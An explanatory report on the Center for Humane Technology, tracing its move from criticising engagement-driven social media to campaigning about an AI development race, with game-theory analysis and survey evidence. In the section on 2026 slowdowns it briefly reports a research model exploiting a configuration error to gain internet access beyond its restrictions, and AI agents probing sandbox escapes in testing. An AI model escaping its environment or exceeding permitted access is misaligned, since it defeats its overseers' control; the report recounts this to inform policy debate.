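# The Center for Humane Technology: from criticism of the attention economy to campaigning on AI

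## How the organization began, and its case against the attention economy

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) is a San Francisco nonprofit that campaigns to change how technology companies design and make money from their products. Tristan Harris, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando founded it in 2018. Its first target was the attention economy, a market in which companies earn money by capturing people's time and attention, usually to sell advertising. Many people know the group from *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary in which all three founders appear. Since 2023 it has worked mainly on AI, applying much of the same reasoning.

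Julie Guirado, the executive director of the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), was previously its chief operating officer, according to the group's *Julie Guirado* page. In the year to June 2025, CHT took in $5.8 million, spent about the same and reported 22 employees, according to a tax filing posted by the data site Siviq. Harris was president and Raskin a program adviser, each on roughly $260,000 including benefits. CHT paid about $793,000 to four outside communications contractors and another $329,000 to the law firm Holland & Knight for legal work and strategy. ProPublica's *Center For Humane Technology*, a collection of the group's earlier filings, shows revenue of $3.6 million and spending of $6.3 million in the year to June 2024. CHT could afford the gap because it had raised $9.5 million the year before, when it turned to AI.

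Donors supply nearly all of this, and outsiders can identify only some of them. Grantable's *Center for Humane Technology*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists $10.0 million in grants between 2020 and 2025. The largest funders listed are the Silicon Valley Community Foundation ($1.9 million), the Lavin Family Foundation and the Foundation to Promote Open Society ($1.0 million each), the National Philanthropic Trust ($860,000) and the Omidyar Network Fund ($800,000). Grantable's total is roughly a third of the contributions in CHT's own filings, which add up to about $28.8 million over the six years to June 2025. Its omissions include $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, and a three-year grant of $600,000 in the Packard Foundation's *Center for Humane Technology* record for 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Center for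 Humane Technology* (2023) entry gives the purpose of its grant as AI policy work and "messaging cohesion within the AI xrisk [existential risk] community". The Silicon Valley Community Foundation mostly passes on money for other donors, whose names the grant data do not show.

### From a slide deck to an organization

Harris studied computer science at Stanford, where he took a class with B. J. Fogg, who ran the university's Persuasive Technology Lab. He joined Google in 2011 when it bought his start-up, Apture. In February 2013 he wrote a 141-slide presentation, "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention". He showed it to a few colleagues, and tens of thousands of Google employees eventually viewed it. In it, he argued that Google, Apple and Facebook should feel an enormous responsibility for whether people spend their days absorbed in their phones.

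At a TEDx event in Brussels in December 2014, Harris presented "Time Well Spent", a slogan for an idea he had worked out with James Williams, also of Google, and Joe Edelman, a former chief technology officer of CouchSurfing. They proposed that designers start from what users need and value, and stop measuring success by minutes on the device. The Center for Humane Technology's *Team and Board* lists Williams and Edelman as co-founders of Time Well Spent. Harris left Google in December 2015 to campaign full time, and the campaign became CHT in 2018.

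By then the companies had picked up the phrase. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced "a major change to how we build Facebook", meant to make time on the site "time well spent". Google announced its Digital Wellbeing tools that May, and Apple announced Screen Time in June. CHT still relied on persuading the industry to change. The Ford Foundation's *Center for Humane Technology* page describes a $500,000 grant, first approved in 2020, for "rapid, coordinated change among technology companies" through advocacy, design standards, education and policy recommendations.

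The companies did not change how they made money. Facebook and Google kept selling advertising. Apple earns most of its revenue from devices and services, so a tool that helps people put down Instagram costs Apple little revenue. Screen Time and Digital Wellbeing count a user's minutes and let the user set limits, so they rely on the self-control that Harris says the apps wear down. In April 2019 the journalist Casey Newton, in *The leader of the Time Well Spent movement has a new crusade*, judged the movement "an outsized success" on the day Harris launched its successor. Harris now used the term "human downgrading" to describe addiction, distraction, isolation, polarization and fake news as one system of harms that feed each other. He had moved from asking designers for better products to blaming the incentives behind them.

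### How the argument runs

The case against the attention economy starts with advertising. A social media company charges advertisers for showing their ads, and the number of ads it can show depends on how long people stay. So its staff track engagement, which is how much and how often people use the product, measured in clicks, time spent or messages. When they test two versions of a screen on live users, they have a reason to keep the one with higher engagement. After thousands of such tests, the product is full of features that keep people using it, even if nobody at the company intended that.

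Harris drew on psychology to describe what survives this selection:

- **Unpredictable rewards.** Someone who checks a phone sometimes finds a message and sometimes finds nothing. Harris compared this to a slot machine, where the uncertainty is what keeps the player pulling the lever.
- **Social approval.** Likes and comments turn other people's opinion into a number, and the number can change at any moment.
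- **Reciprocity.** A friend request or a visible "read" mark leaves the recipient feeling that they owe a response.
- **Notifications.** An alert brings a person back at a time the company picks, and the fear of missing something important makes alerts hard to switch off.

His remedy followed from the diagnosis. Companies should make their products more predictable and drop the variable rewards.

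Infinite scroll, which Raskin designed in 2006, is one example of this mechanism. Long lists used to be split into numbered pages, and readers had to click to see the next one. With infinite scroll, code in the page tracks how far down the reader has gone and adds more items before the last one comes into view. The reader never reaches the bottom, and so never has to decide whether to continue. Harris's comparison to a slot machine also applies, because the reader doesn't know what the next post will be. The more the reader scrolls, the more ads the site can show.

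In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) studied American users of X, formerly Twitter, who saw a median of 94 posts a day. Their software adjusted the feed about every 30 posts. If pages were that long, the median user would have met a "next page" link about three times a day. Infinite scroll would remove only those few decisions, which matters only if people would have left at those points. It also saves the reader a click and a wait. Time spent can rise because people are enjoying themselves or because they cannot stop, so neither the company nor its critics can tell from that metric alone whether users are benefiting or being harmed.

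### What experiments have found

CHT has made three main claims about the damage these products do: they are addictive, they harm mental health and they polarize people. Good experiments have tested the claims about mental health and polarization.

The largest experiment on social media and mental health is reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025). Before the 2020 US election, they recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27 percent of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The rest got $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the groups differed only in the length of the deactivation and the payment. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the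 past four weeks.

People who left Facebook improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of the three answers, and people who left Instagram by 0.041. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread.) These effects are small compared with those of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioral therapy, which average 0.27 standard deviations. Averaged over the three questions and both platforms, the change is equivalent to 3.8 percent of people moving from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". The magazine Reason (2025) objected to a post on X that played up both results, noting that the Instagram effect is not statistically significant once the researchers correct for the number of outcomes they tested. Reason is right about this, but the Facebook effect remains significant after the correction. The largest estimate, 0.111, is for women aged 18 to 24 on Instagram,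 a group that critics of the platform have long worried about. But Allcott and colleagues had not specified that comparison in advance, so it is best treated as a possible effect for the next study to test.

This doesn't necessarily mean the harm is small, because people replaced much of the lost time with other apps. Those who quit Facebook cut their use of it by 37 minutes a day, but their total time on phone apps fell by only 9 minutes. Those who quit Instagram showed no significant drop in total app time. The experiment therefore compares Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and whatever else people used instead, and CHT's critique covers most of those too. The switching also fits CHT's view that apps compete for the same attention.

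The study has two further limitations. It included nobody under 18, although much of the public argument is about children. It also took people off the platform one at a time while their friends stayed on, so it could not detect harm that comes from everyone being there at once. Allcott and colleagues cite earlier work by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin on Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005, which found that students' mental health got worse. This supports the claim that social media can do harm, but it does not fit well with CHT's explanation, because Facebook had no news feed at the time and so neither infinite scroll nor a feed ranked for engagement could have caused the harm.

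The deactivation study provides only limited evidence about addiction. Before the experiment, about 90 percent of participants used Facebook on a given day. In the group offered $150, this fell to between 15 and 20 percent, so most of them could stop for $25 a week. But fewer than one in a hundred of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, and someone who could not face giving up Facebook probably would not have volunteered.

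The evidence on polarization has shifted more. As part of the same 2020 election project, researchers working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. In a separate test, they changed how much people saw from politically like-minded sources. Piccardi and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that neither change had a detectable effect on polarization. These results were evidence against the view that the ranking algorithm was to blame.

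Piccardi and colleagues suspected that the earlier tests had changed the wrong thing, since a chronological feed can still be full of abuse. In the summer of 2024 they had 1,256 American X users install a browser extension that could re-sort the feed as it loaded. A large language model (the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) scored each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with four or more counted as hostile. For seven days the extension moved hostile posts down for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

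Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts warmed by 2.1 degrees, and those who saw more cooled by 2.5. Both results are only just statistically significant, and the plausible range for the first is 0.15 to 4.06. *Science* published the experiment in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist who was not involved, told Science Media Centre Spain that two degrees might look small but amounts to about three years of ordinary change in American attitudes. The experiment does not show whether the effect of a single week lasts.

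This is the best support so far for CHT's claim that what a feed promotes can make people more hostile. It is weaker support for CHT's account of why feeds promote hostile posts. If hostility held people's attention, removing it should have reduced engagement on X, but Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, sessions, reposts or likes. Political posts did attract more engagement than other posts, so a feed ranked by engagement probably does favor politics, but hostile political posts did no better than moderate ones. If that holds up in larger samples, platforms could show less hostility without losing much engagement, and the advertising model would not force them to keep it.

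A later experiment helps explain the null results of 2020. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The sample was 4,965 people, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. The algorithmic feed raised engagement, as CHT would predict. It also moved opinion to the right. People who switched to it became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that matter to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the shift, because by then users had followed conservative activist accounts, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. The Meta participants of 2020 had used ranked feeds for years, so a similar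 effect may have set in before the experiments began. Although opinion shifted on X, the measures of partisanship and of hostility between parties did not change.

### The objection to repentant insiders

Other critics of the technology industry have accepted much of this diagnosis but asked why Harris should be the one to deliver it. Maria Farrell, who had worked for years on digital rights, raised this objection in *The Prodigal Techbro* (The Conversationalist, 2020). She compared technology executives who undergo a sudden awakening to the prodigal son, whose father throws him a feast after he squanders his inheritance and gives nothing to the brother who stayed home and worked. The executives, she wrote, go on to collect op-eds, TED talks, book deals and think-tank money, along with "the mantle of moral and expert authority". Her examples include Harris and CHT.

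Farrell wished these men well and was glad that Harris was exposing his former employer's methods. But she objected that activists who had never taken the companies' money were getting far less of the scarce attention and funding available. She also saw a moral hazard, because if people can profit from the industry first and from repentance later, few have a reason to refuse to take part at the start. She named people she would rather hear from, including Nighat Dad of Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, Gus Hosein of Privacy International and Bianca Wylie, who fought a Google sister company's plans for a district of Toronto.

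CHT's list of allies and advisers partly supports Farrell's argument. It includes several industry figures, such as Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, and Justin Rosenstein, co-inventor of the "like" button. It also includes critics from outside the industry, such as Natasha Schüll, an anthropologist who studied slot machines well before Harris used them as a metaphor, but none of the activists Farrell praised.

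The best defense of the insiders is that they know things outsiders have to infer. Raskin can explain what infinite scroll does to a reader because he built it, and he has since testified against Meta. That justifies listening to him about design, but it does not answer Farrell's objection about money. The Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Open Society foundations all support digital rights groups as well as CHT, so these organizations compete for the same grants.

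## Why CHT describes AI risk as a race

In March 2023, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4, Harris and Raskin gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma", which extended their account of social media to AI. Harris told the podcaster Chris Williamson in 2026 that people inside the major AI labs had called him in January 2023. He said they thought competition between the labs was out of control and wanted CHT to alert Washington (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026).

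The talk starts from three rules, which Raskin sets out early in The Singju Post's transcript. The first is that a new technology creates new responsibilities. Raskin says nobody needed a legal right to privacy until mass-produced cameras came onto the market. The second is that a technology that confers power starts a race, and the third is that the race ends in tragedy if the competitors don't coordinate. Harris calls this a race dynamic, in which each competitor hurries because it expects the others to, though all might prefer a slower pace. He thinks the AI companies do not want to be in this position, but says "None of them can stop it on their own."

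Harris and Raskin present social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI. On TikTok, for example, an AI system only selects from videos people have posted, predicting which one will keep a user scrolling. "Second contact" is with AI that creates content, such as large language models and image generators. Harris says humanity lost the first contact, and lists addiction, shortened attention spans, polarization, fake news and the breakdown of democracy among the results. Experiments on social media support some of these claims much better than others, so the list is a weak basis for predicting the effects of the next technology.

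CHT's case for acting early depends more on how society then came to rely on social media. By the time the public recognized the problems, Harris argues, teenagers needed an Instagram or Snapchat account to have a social life, journalists needed Twitter to find readers, and election campaigns ran through the same feeds. He calls this entanglement, and thinks it is why social media is now so hard to regulate. So he and Raskin wanted companies to slow the public release of large language models before society came to depend on them. Research could continue, but companies would have to show that a product was safe before releasing it, as drug and aircraft makers do.

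Acting before a technology becomes entangled means acting before anyone can measure most of the harm. Raskin concedes in the talk that people will ask to see the harm and that it will be hard to point to.

### What the companies compete for

Harris and Raskin expected the contest for attention to turn into a "race to intimacy", in which AI companies compete for the closest place in a user's emotional life. Harris's example was Replika, a companion chatbot (one that acts as a friend, partner or fictional character). Raskin predicted that whichever chatbot had the "primary intimate relationship in your life" would win. They also worried about Snapchat, which had just put a chatbot at the top of users' chat lists, where it would still answer after their friends had gone to bed. When Raskin posed as a 13-year-old about to travel with someone 18 years older, the chatbot responded enthusiastically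 and gave no warning. The exchange is evidence that Snapchat released the chatbot carelessly, but it doesn't show that the company was trying to make children attached to it.

By late 2025 CHT thought the race to intimacy was well under way. The introduction to its podcast episode *Ask Us Anything 2025* (2025) describes millions of people, including vulnerable teenagers, forming deep emotional bonds with chatbots. Harris says companies seek such users because intimate conversations provide training data that competitors lack, and because a user who starts young may stay for life. He adds that Google considered Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, too risky to offer itself. If so, a large company did decline to join this race, but another company released the product anyway. Harris also cites Vibes and Sora, apps for AI-generated video that Meta and OpenAI had just released, as a new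 form of the old contest for attention.

Popularity alone can't confirm a race to intimacy, though. People may grow attached to a chatbot because it is useful and always available, just as they may spend longer on a feed because they enjoy it. Better evidence would be a company testing two versions of a chatbot and keeping the one users found harder to leave. In the episode, Harris and Raskin mostly infer motives.

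Raskin's prediction that the most intimate chatbot would win has held up less well, and CHT now describes the main prize differently. In the same episode, Harris describes a cycle. A company launches an impressive model, which attracts users. The users supply more training data, and their numbers attract investors, whose money pays for engineers and data centers. All of this goes into the next model. Many of these companies make no profit, and Harris thinks they are after technological dominance. Raskin goes further in Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, saying that once AI can automate coding, it can help to make better AI. Whoever reaches that point first could in theory gain a runaway lead, including the ability to out-hack every enemy.

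CHT's original remedy, which Harris and Raskin proposed in 2023, was to slow the public release of AI while allowing research to continue. If the decisive race is to build AI that improves AI, that remedy may not slow it, because a company could do the work at full speed inside its lab without releasing anything.

### A worked example of the race

A simple game with illustrative payoffs shows what it means for a company to be unable to stop on its own. Two companies each choose to slow down or race, without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 1.

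Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival slows, the company gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the rival races, the company gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Both companies therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had slowed.

In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), an interview from October, Harris suggested a way out. The race changes, he said, once the fear of everyone losing exceeds the fear of losing to a rival. This can be modeled by cutting each company's payoff from 2 to 0 when both race, which makes that outcome worse than losing to the rival. A company that expects its rival to race should now slow down, but one that expects its rival to slow down still gets 4 by racing and only 3 by slowing. Each company would therefore like to race while the other slows. If neither can tell what the other will do, the equilibrium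 is for each to race half the time, so both race, and get 0, one time in four.

So greater fear of a shared disaster is not enough in this version. Harris's claim would hold if one company racing alone could also cause the disaster, which is plausible for an AI system that escapes its developer's control. That risk would lower the lone racer's payoff of 4, and if the payoff fell below 3, slowing would be the better choice in both cases. Each company would have to believe that racing is dangerous even if it races alone.

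Liability, meaning having to pay for the harm one causes, could work without any such belief. Expected liability is the chance of having to pay multiplied by the amount, and it can be represented by subtracting 2 from every racing payoff in the original game. If the rival slows, a player then gets 3 from slowing and 2 from racing. If the rival races, the player gets 1 from slowing and 0 from racing.

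| | Original game | Both racing pays 0 | Racing costs 2 extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the rival slows | slow 3, race 4 | slow 3, race 4 | slow 3, race 2 |
| If the rival races | slow 1, race 2 | slow 1, race 0 | slow 1, race 0 |
| Best choice | race | the opposite of the rival | slow |

Any charge above 1 would be enough here, because racing never adds more than 1 to a player's payoff. A bigger prize requires a bigger charge, and CHT thinks the prize is enormous. Harris says in the 2025 episode that company leaders who expect the winner to "own the world" will treat billion-dollar lawsuits as "acceptable collateral damage". If he is right, ordinary damages won't stop the race at the frontier, though they might well change how a company designs a chatbot for teenagers. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly concludes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that liability is a vital tool but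 isn't enough on its own.

### The companies that slowed down in 2026

Nobody in the original game slows down without an agreement or a penalty. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic did.

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused AI training for two weeks after a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) were still on hold, while smaller runs and work on products continued. OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost". In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its defenses and have teams of AI agents look for ways out of their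 restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. OpenAI resumed training on October 1.

Without such an incident to respond to, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Lotz (2026) reported the delay on November 30 in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, two months after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first called for a slowdown. The passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* gives two main reasons: better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and better alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when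 the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The six-week delay probably gained very little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that it pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Research continued during the six weeks, so most of the progress did too. Anthropic's other experiment, waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research, would cause a longer delay. If the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress that Lifland expects, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later.

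A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle on a fake pause after such a public statement. That gives competitors some reassurance, but they need something firmer before they slow down in response.

These cases count against the strict reading of Harris's claim, because they show that a company can stop part of its work for weeks without an agreement and stay in the race. They don't show whether it could stop for a year. OpenAI also had its own reasons to pause, since its model had just got around its restrictions and carrying on could have hurt the company more than losing a few days.

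The original game is also played only once. Suppose the two companies play it repeatedly and can see each other's choices, and each slows until the other races, then races forever. A company that races first gains 1 in that round, by getting 4 instead of 3, then loses 1 in every later round, by getting 2 instead of 3. It will keep slowing if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. This fails if the companies can't observe each other, or if a single round decides the contest permanently, as Raskin fears it might with self-improving AI.

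Several people in the industry want to fix the first of these problems. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". At a staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI says it will also seek compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Fudan University describes a proposal for laboratories in several countries to suspend work at the same time, with verification, because a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims. These positions are consistent with CHT's third rule.

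### Whether the companies are trapped

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and he rejects the idea that competition decides how a company behaves. He writes that good choices can spread through the same market. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". In terms of the game, recruits and customers raise the payoff for behaving well.

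CHT accepts that people choose what to build. Harris told Williamson that "there are human beings making choices" behind every product, and that nobody has to build autoplaying videos. But he says that if Anthropic releases weaker models more slowly than its rivals, it loses users, investors and its role in policymaking, and its commitment to safety no longer affects anything. To remedy this, he wants a rule that binds every company.

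Mowshowitz answers Amodei more sharply, arguing that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also lead on safety, and that this encourages others to compete on both. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates this with invented odds. If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when you hurry, but only 60 percent when anyone else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. But every company can convince itself that it has the better odds.

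Saying that no company can stop racing also gives each one an excuse to continue, and it is in tension with CHT's wish to hold particular companies liable for what they build.

Talk of a race may speed the race up. In the original game, such talk makes no difference, because each company races whatever it expects its rival to do. But suppose a lone racer gets 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because customers punish it. Slowing is then best if the rival slows (3 against 2.5), and racing is best if the rival races (2 against 1). A company should slow only if it puts the chance that its rival will slow at two-thirds or more. Convincing it that everyone is racing could therefore make it race. CHT's descriptions of the prize might have a similar effect on an ambitious executive or a nervous government.

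Harris tries to counter this by insisting that the outcome is not inevitable. In the 2025 episode he points out that countries know how to build cobalt bombs but have not built them, and that they rejected blinding laser weapons as inhumane. If his account of the calls in January 2023 is right, the companies were already racing before he said so in public, so CHT is unlikely to have started the race. Warnings like these could still have added to it.

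### The China objection

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would take the lead. In the 2023 talk, Harris answered that reckless release would itself make America lose, because a society flooded with AI scams and fakes can't govern itself. China's government considered large language models unsafe because it could not control their output, and was keeping them from its public. Raskin added that China often followed American work quickly, with the help of openly released models. Meta's new language model had leaked online within days of its release to researchers. Slower releases would therefore slow China too, and American export controls on advanced chips were already doing so.

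Some of this is out of date. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, have since released large language models to the public, and Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The point about copying has held up better. The commenter with the invented odds thinks Chinese companies have started to fall behind because OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation (training a model on another model's output) harder. That is only one person's view, but it fits Raskin's view that China's pace depends partly on what American companies make available.

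The objection's importance depends on how long the slowdown lasts. Anthropic's six-week delay equals about an eighth to a quarter of the lead Amodei describes, so the United States could stay ahead even if China did nothing in return. Mowshowitz agrees that the lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. Amodei still opposes a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

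Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the lead allows, so he thinks the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate. The pause would gain time and show Beijing that the offer is serious. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

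## Taking the warning to the public: films, talks and a podcast

Only governments can pass a rule that binds every AI company, and CHT has put much of its effort into reaching the voters who might demand one. Near the end of their 2023 talk "The AI Dilemma", Harris and Raskin described their model for this work, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that about 100 million Americans watched. Officials, scientists and writers debated nuclear policy live on air afterwards. Harris says in The Singju Post's transcript that Russians saw the film in 1987 and it helped both countries understand what a full-scale war would mean. Raskin wanted a televised discussion about AI among the heads of the labs, safety experts and civic groups.

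### The films, the talk and the podcast

*The Social Dilemma* has had the largest audience. Jeff Orlowski directed it, and CHT's founders made much of its argument in interviews. Netflix released it in September 2020, and 38 million households watched it in the first 28 days. It ranked second among Netflix documentaries, behind *American Murder* with 52 million, according to The Streamable's *‘Enola Holmes’, ‘The Old Guard’, and ‘Project Power’ Saw 75+ Million Viewers*. But What's on Netflix explains that Netflix's 28-day figures at the time counted anyone who had watched for two minutes, so they measure how many people started a film. CHT's *Awareness in Action* gives a total of more than 100 million viewers in 190 countries as of 2025. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, had already used nearly the same figures when he introduced the talk in March 2023.

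Facebook complained in a seven-point rebuttal, *What The Social Dilemma Gets Wrong* (2020), that the film "buries the substance in sensationalism" and makes social media a scapegoat for complex problems. It also objected that the filmmakers relied on people who had left the industry years earlier and included no current employees or experts who disagreed. According to ThePrint (2020), Facebook said it built its products to "create value", not to be addictive. The objection about missing voices is reasonable, but the statement about intent doesn't answer CHT's argument that testing for engagement produces compulsive products even when nobody intends it.

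Harris and Raskin gave "The AI Dilemma" privately in San Francisco on March 9, 2023. They also presented the slides to heads of institutions and major media organizations in New York and Washington. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023) says the aim was to close the gap between what chief executives tell the public and what worried people inside the labs were telling CHT. The group released the talk as a podcast episode on March 24 and posted the video, which has had more than 3.3 million views, on April 5. The video's description encourages viewers to call their political representatives and lists sources for many of the talk's claims (Center for Humane Technology, *The A.I. Dilemma*, 2023).

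CHT has run its podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*, since 2019. It belongs to the TED Audio Collective, and TED Tech, another podcast in the collective, also carried the talk. The talk was episode 65 of CHT's podcast, and Center for Humane Technology's *Here’s Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future* (2026), from April 2, was episode 131, so CHT released about 22 episodes a year between the two. The podcast lets the group develop arguments at length and correct its mistakes. For example, Harris had said that the journalist Maria Ressa at one point received 80 hate messages an hour, and CHT corrected this to more than 90 in the notes to Harris, Barcay and Raskin's *Spotlight on AI*.

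*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas on March 27, 2026. Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, directed it with Charlie Tyrell. Roher, whose wife was pregnant, builds the film around whether this is a good time to have a child. Harris is one of the prominent critics he interviews. Facebook's 2020 complaint would not apply to this film, because Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all appear. Mark Zuckerberg declined, and Elon Musk agreed but never showed up, according to Brian Tallerico's *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* (2026).

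CHT used the film's release to recruit people for a campaign. Its *“The AI Doc” Opens Friday* urged readers to bring friends, gave them a discussion guide and sent them to the website of the Human Movement, where they could join a "growing global demand for a more humane AI future". CHT reasons that "clarity creates agency", meaning that people who understand the problem will feel able to act on it.

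Audience figures can't show whether that happens. Finding out would require questioning viewers before and after a film and, ideally, comparing them with similar people who had not seen it. Even then, the people who choose to come may already agree. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large this problem can be. Before an event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5 percent on average. AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2 percent. Daniel Kwan, a producer of *The AI Doc*, hopes to reach people who have avoided the subject, but those people are the least likely to buy a ticket.

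### Half of AI researchers

Harris said twice in the talk that half of AI researchers believe there is a 10 percent or greater chance of humans going extinct because we can't control AI. He asked the audience to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it thought it had a 10 percent chance of crashing.

His source was the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a research group. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 replied. Many of the questions went only to random subsets of them, and 162 people answered the one Harris used, which asked how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, so at least half of the 162 gave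 that figure or a higher one.

Harris was therefore citing a real result, but he left out "disempowerment", which covers futures in which people survive. He also chose the more alarming of two similar questions. The other was about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, and its median answer was 5 percent. That median should have been at least as high as the one Harris cited, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. AI Impacts suggests that the gap could be noise between the two groups of respondents, or the common mistake of judging a specific story more likely than a general one.

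The successor survey in 2023 was much larger. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers and 2,778 replied. The medians did not move:

| Extinction or severe disempowerment from... | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances in general | 5% (149 people) | 5% (1,321 people) |
| Human inability to control AI | 10% (162 people) | 10% (661 people) |
| AI advances within 100 years | not asked | 5% (655 people) |

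So Harris's number was not a result of the small sample, and probably not of worried researchers being keen to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, notes that the invitation did not mention risk. Respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same 5 percent median as everyone else.

Other researchers object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions were written from a doomer's perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. The extinction questions in the table did not state that assumption, but his doubt that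 most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis applies to them too. Grace also sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, but she values them because they disprove the idea that nobody working in AI is worried.

The comparison with the plane fails because the researchers were guessing about machines that nobody had built. Aircraft engineers can test a wing until it breaks, and they have records of earlier crashes.

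In a newer survey, reported in Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. Only about 3 percent named existential risk, while 11 percent named malicious use. The survey shows that extinction is the main worry of fewer researchers than the talk might have led an audience to assume. It doesn't show that researchers think the risk is negligible, so it doesn't necessarily contradict AI Impacts. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still worry more about fraud or jobs.

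Some people who build AI now state odds like these publicly. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in September that Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10 percent. That is one informed person's estimate, and it is more alarming than Harris's statistic because it gives a timeframe.

### The last human election

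Raskin also predicted that "2024 will be the last human election". He meant that people would still run for office, but as figureheads, and that whoever had more computing power would win. AI would write campaign messages and test them on the whole population, while bots spent years building relationships with voters to persuade them. CHT's source list for the talk has nothing to support this.

AI did not dominate the elections of 2024. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's campaigns. About half were not meant to deceive anyone, and people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. This evidence doesn't settle whether Raskin was right, because his claim was about elections after 2024, and the next American presidential election is in 2028.

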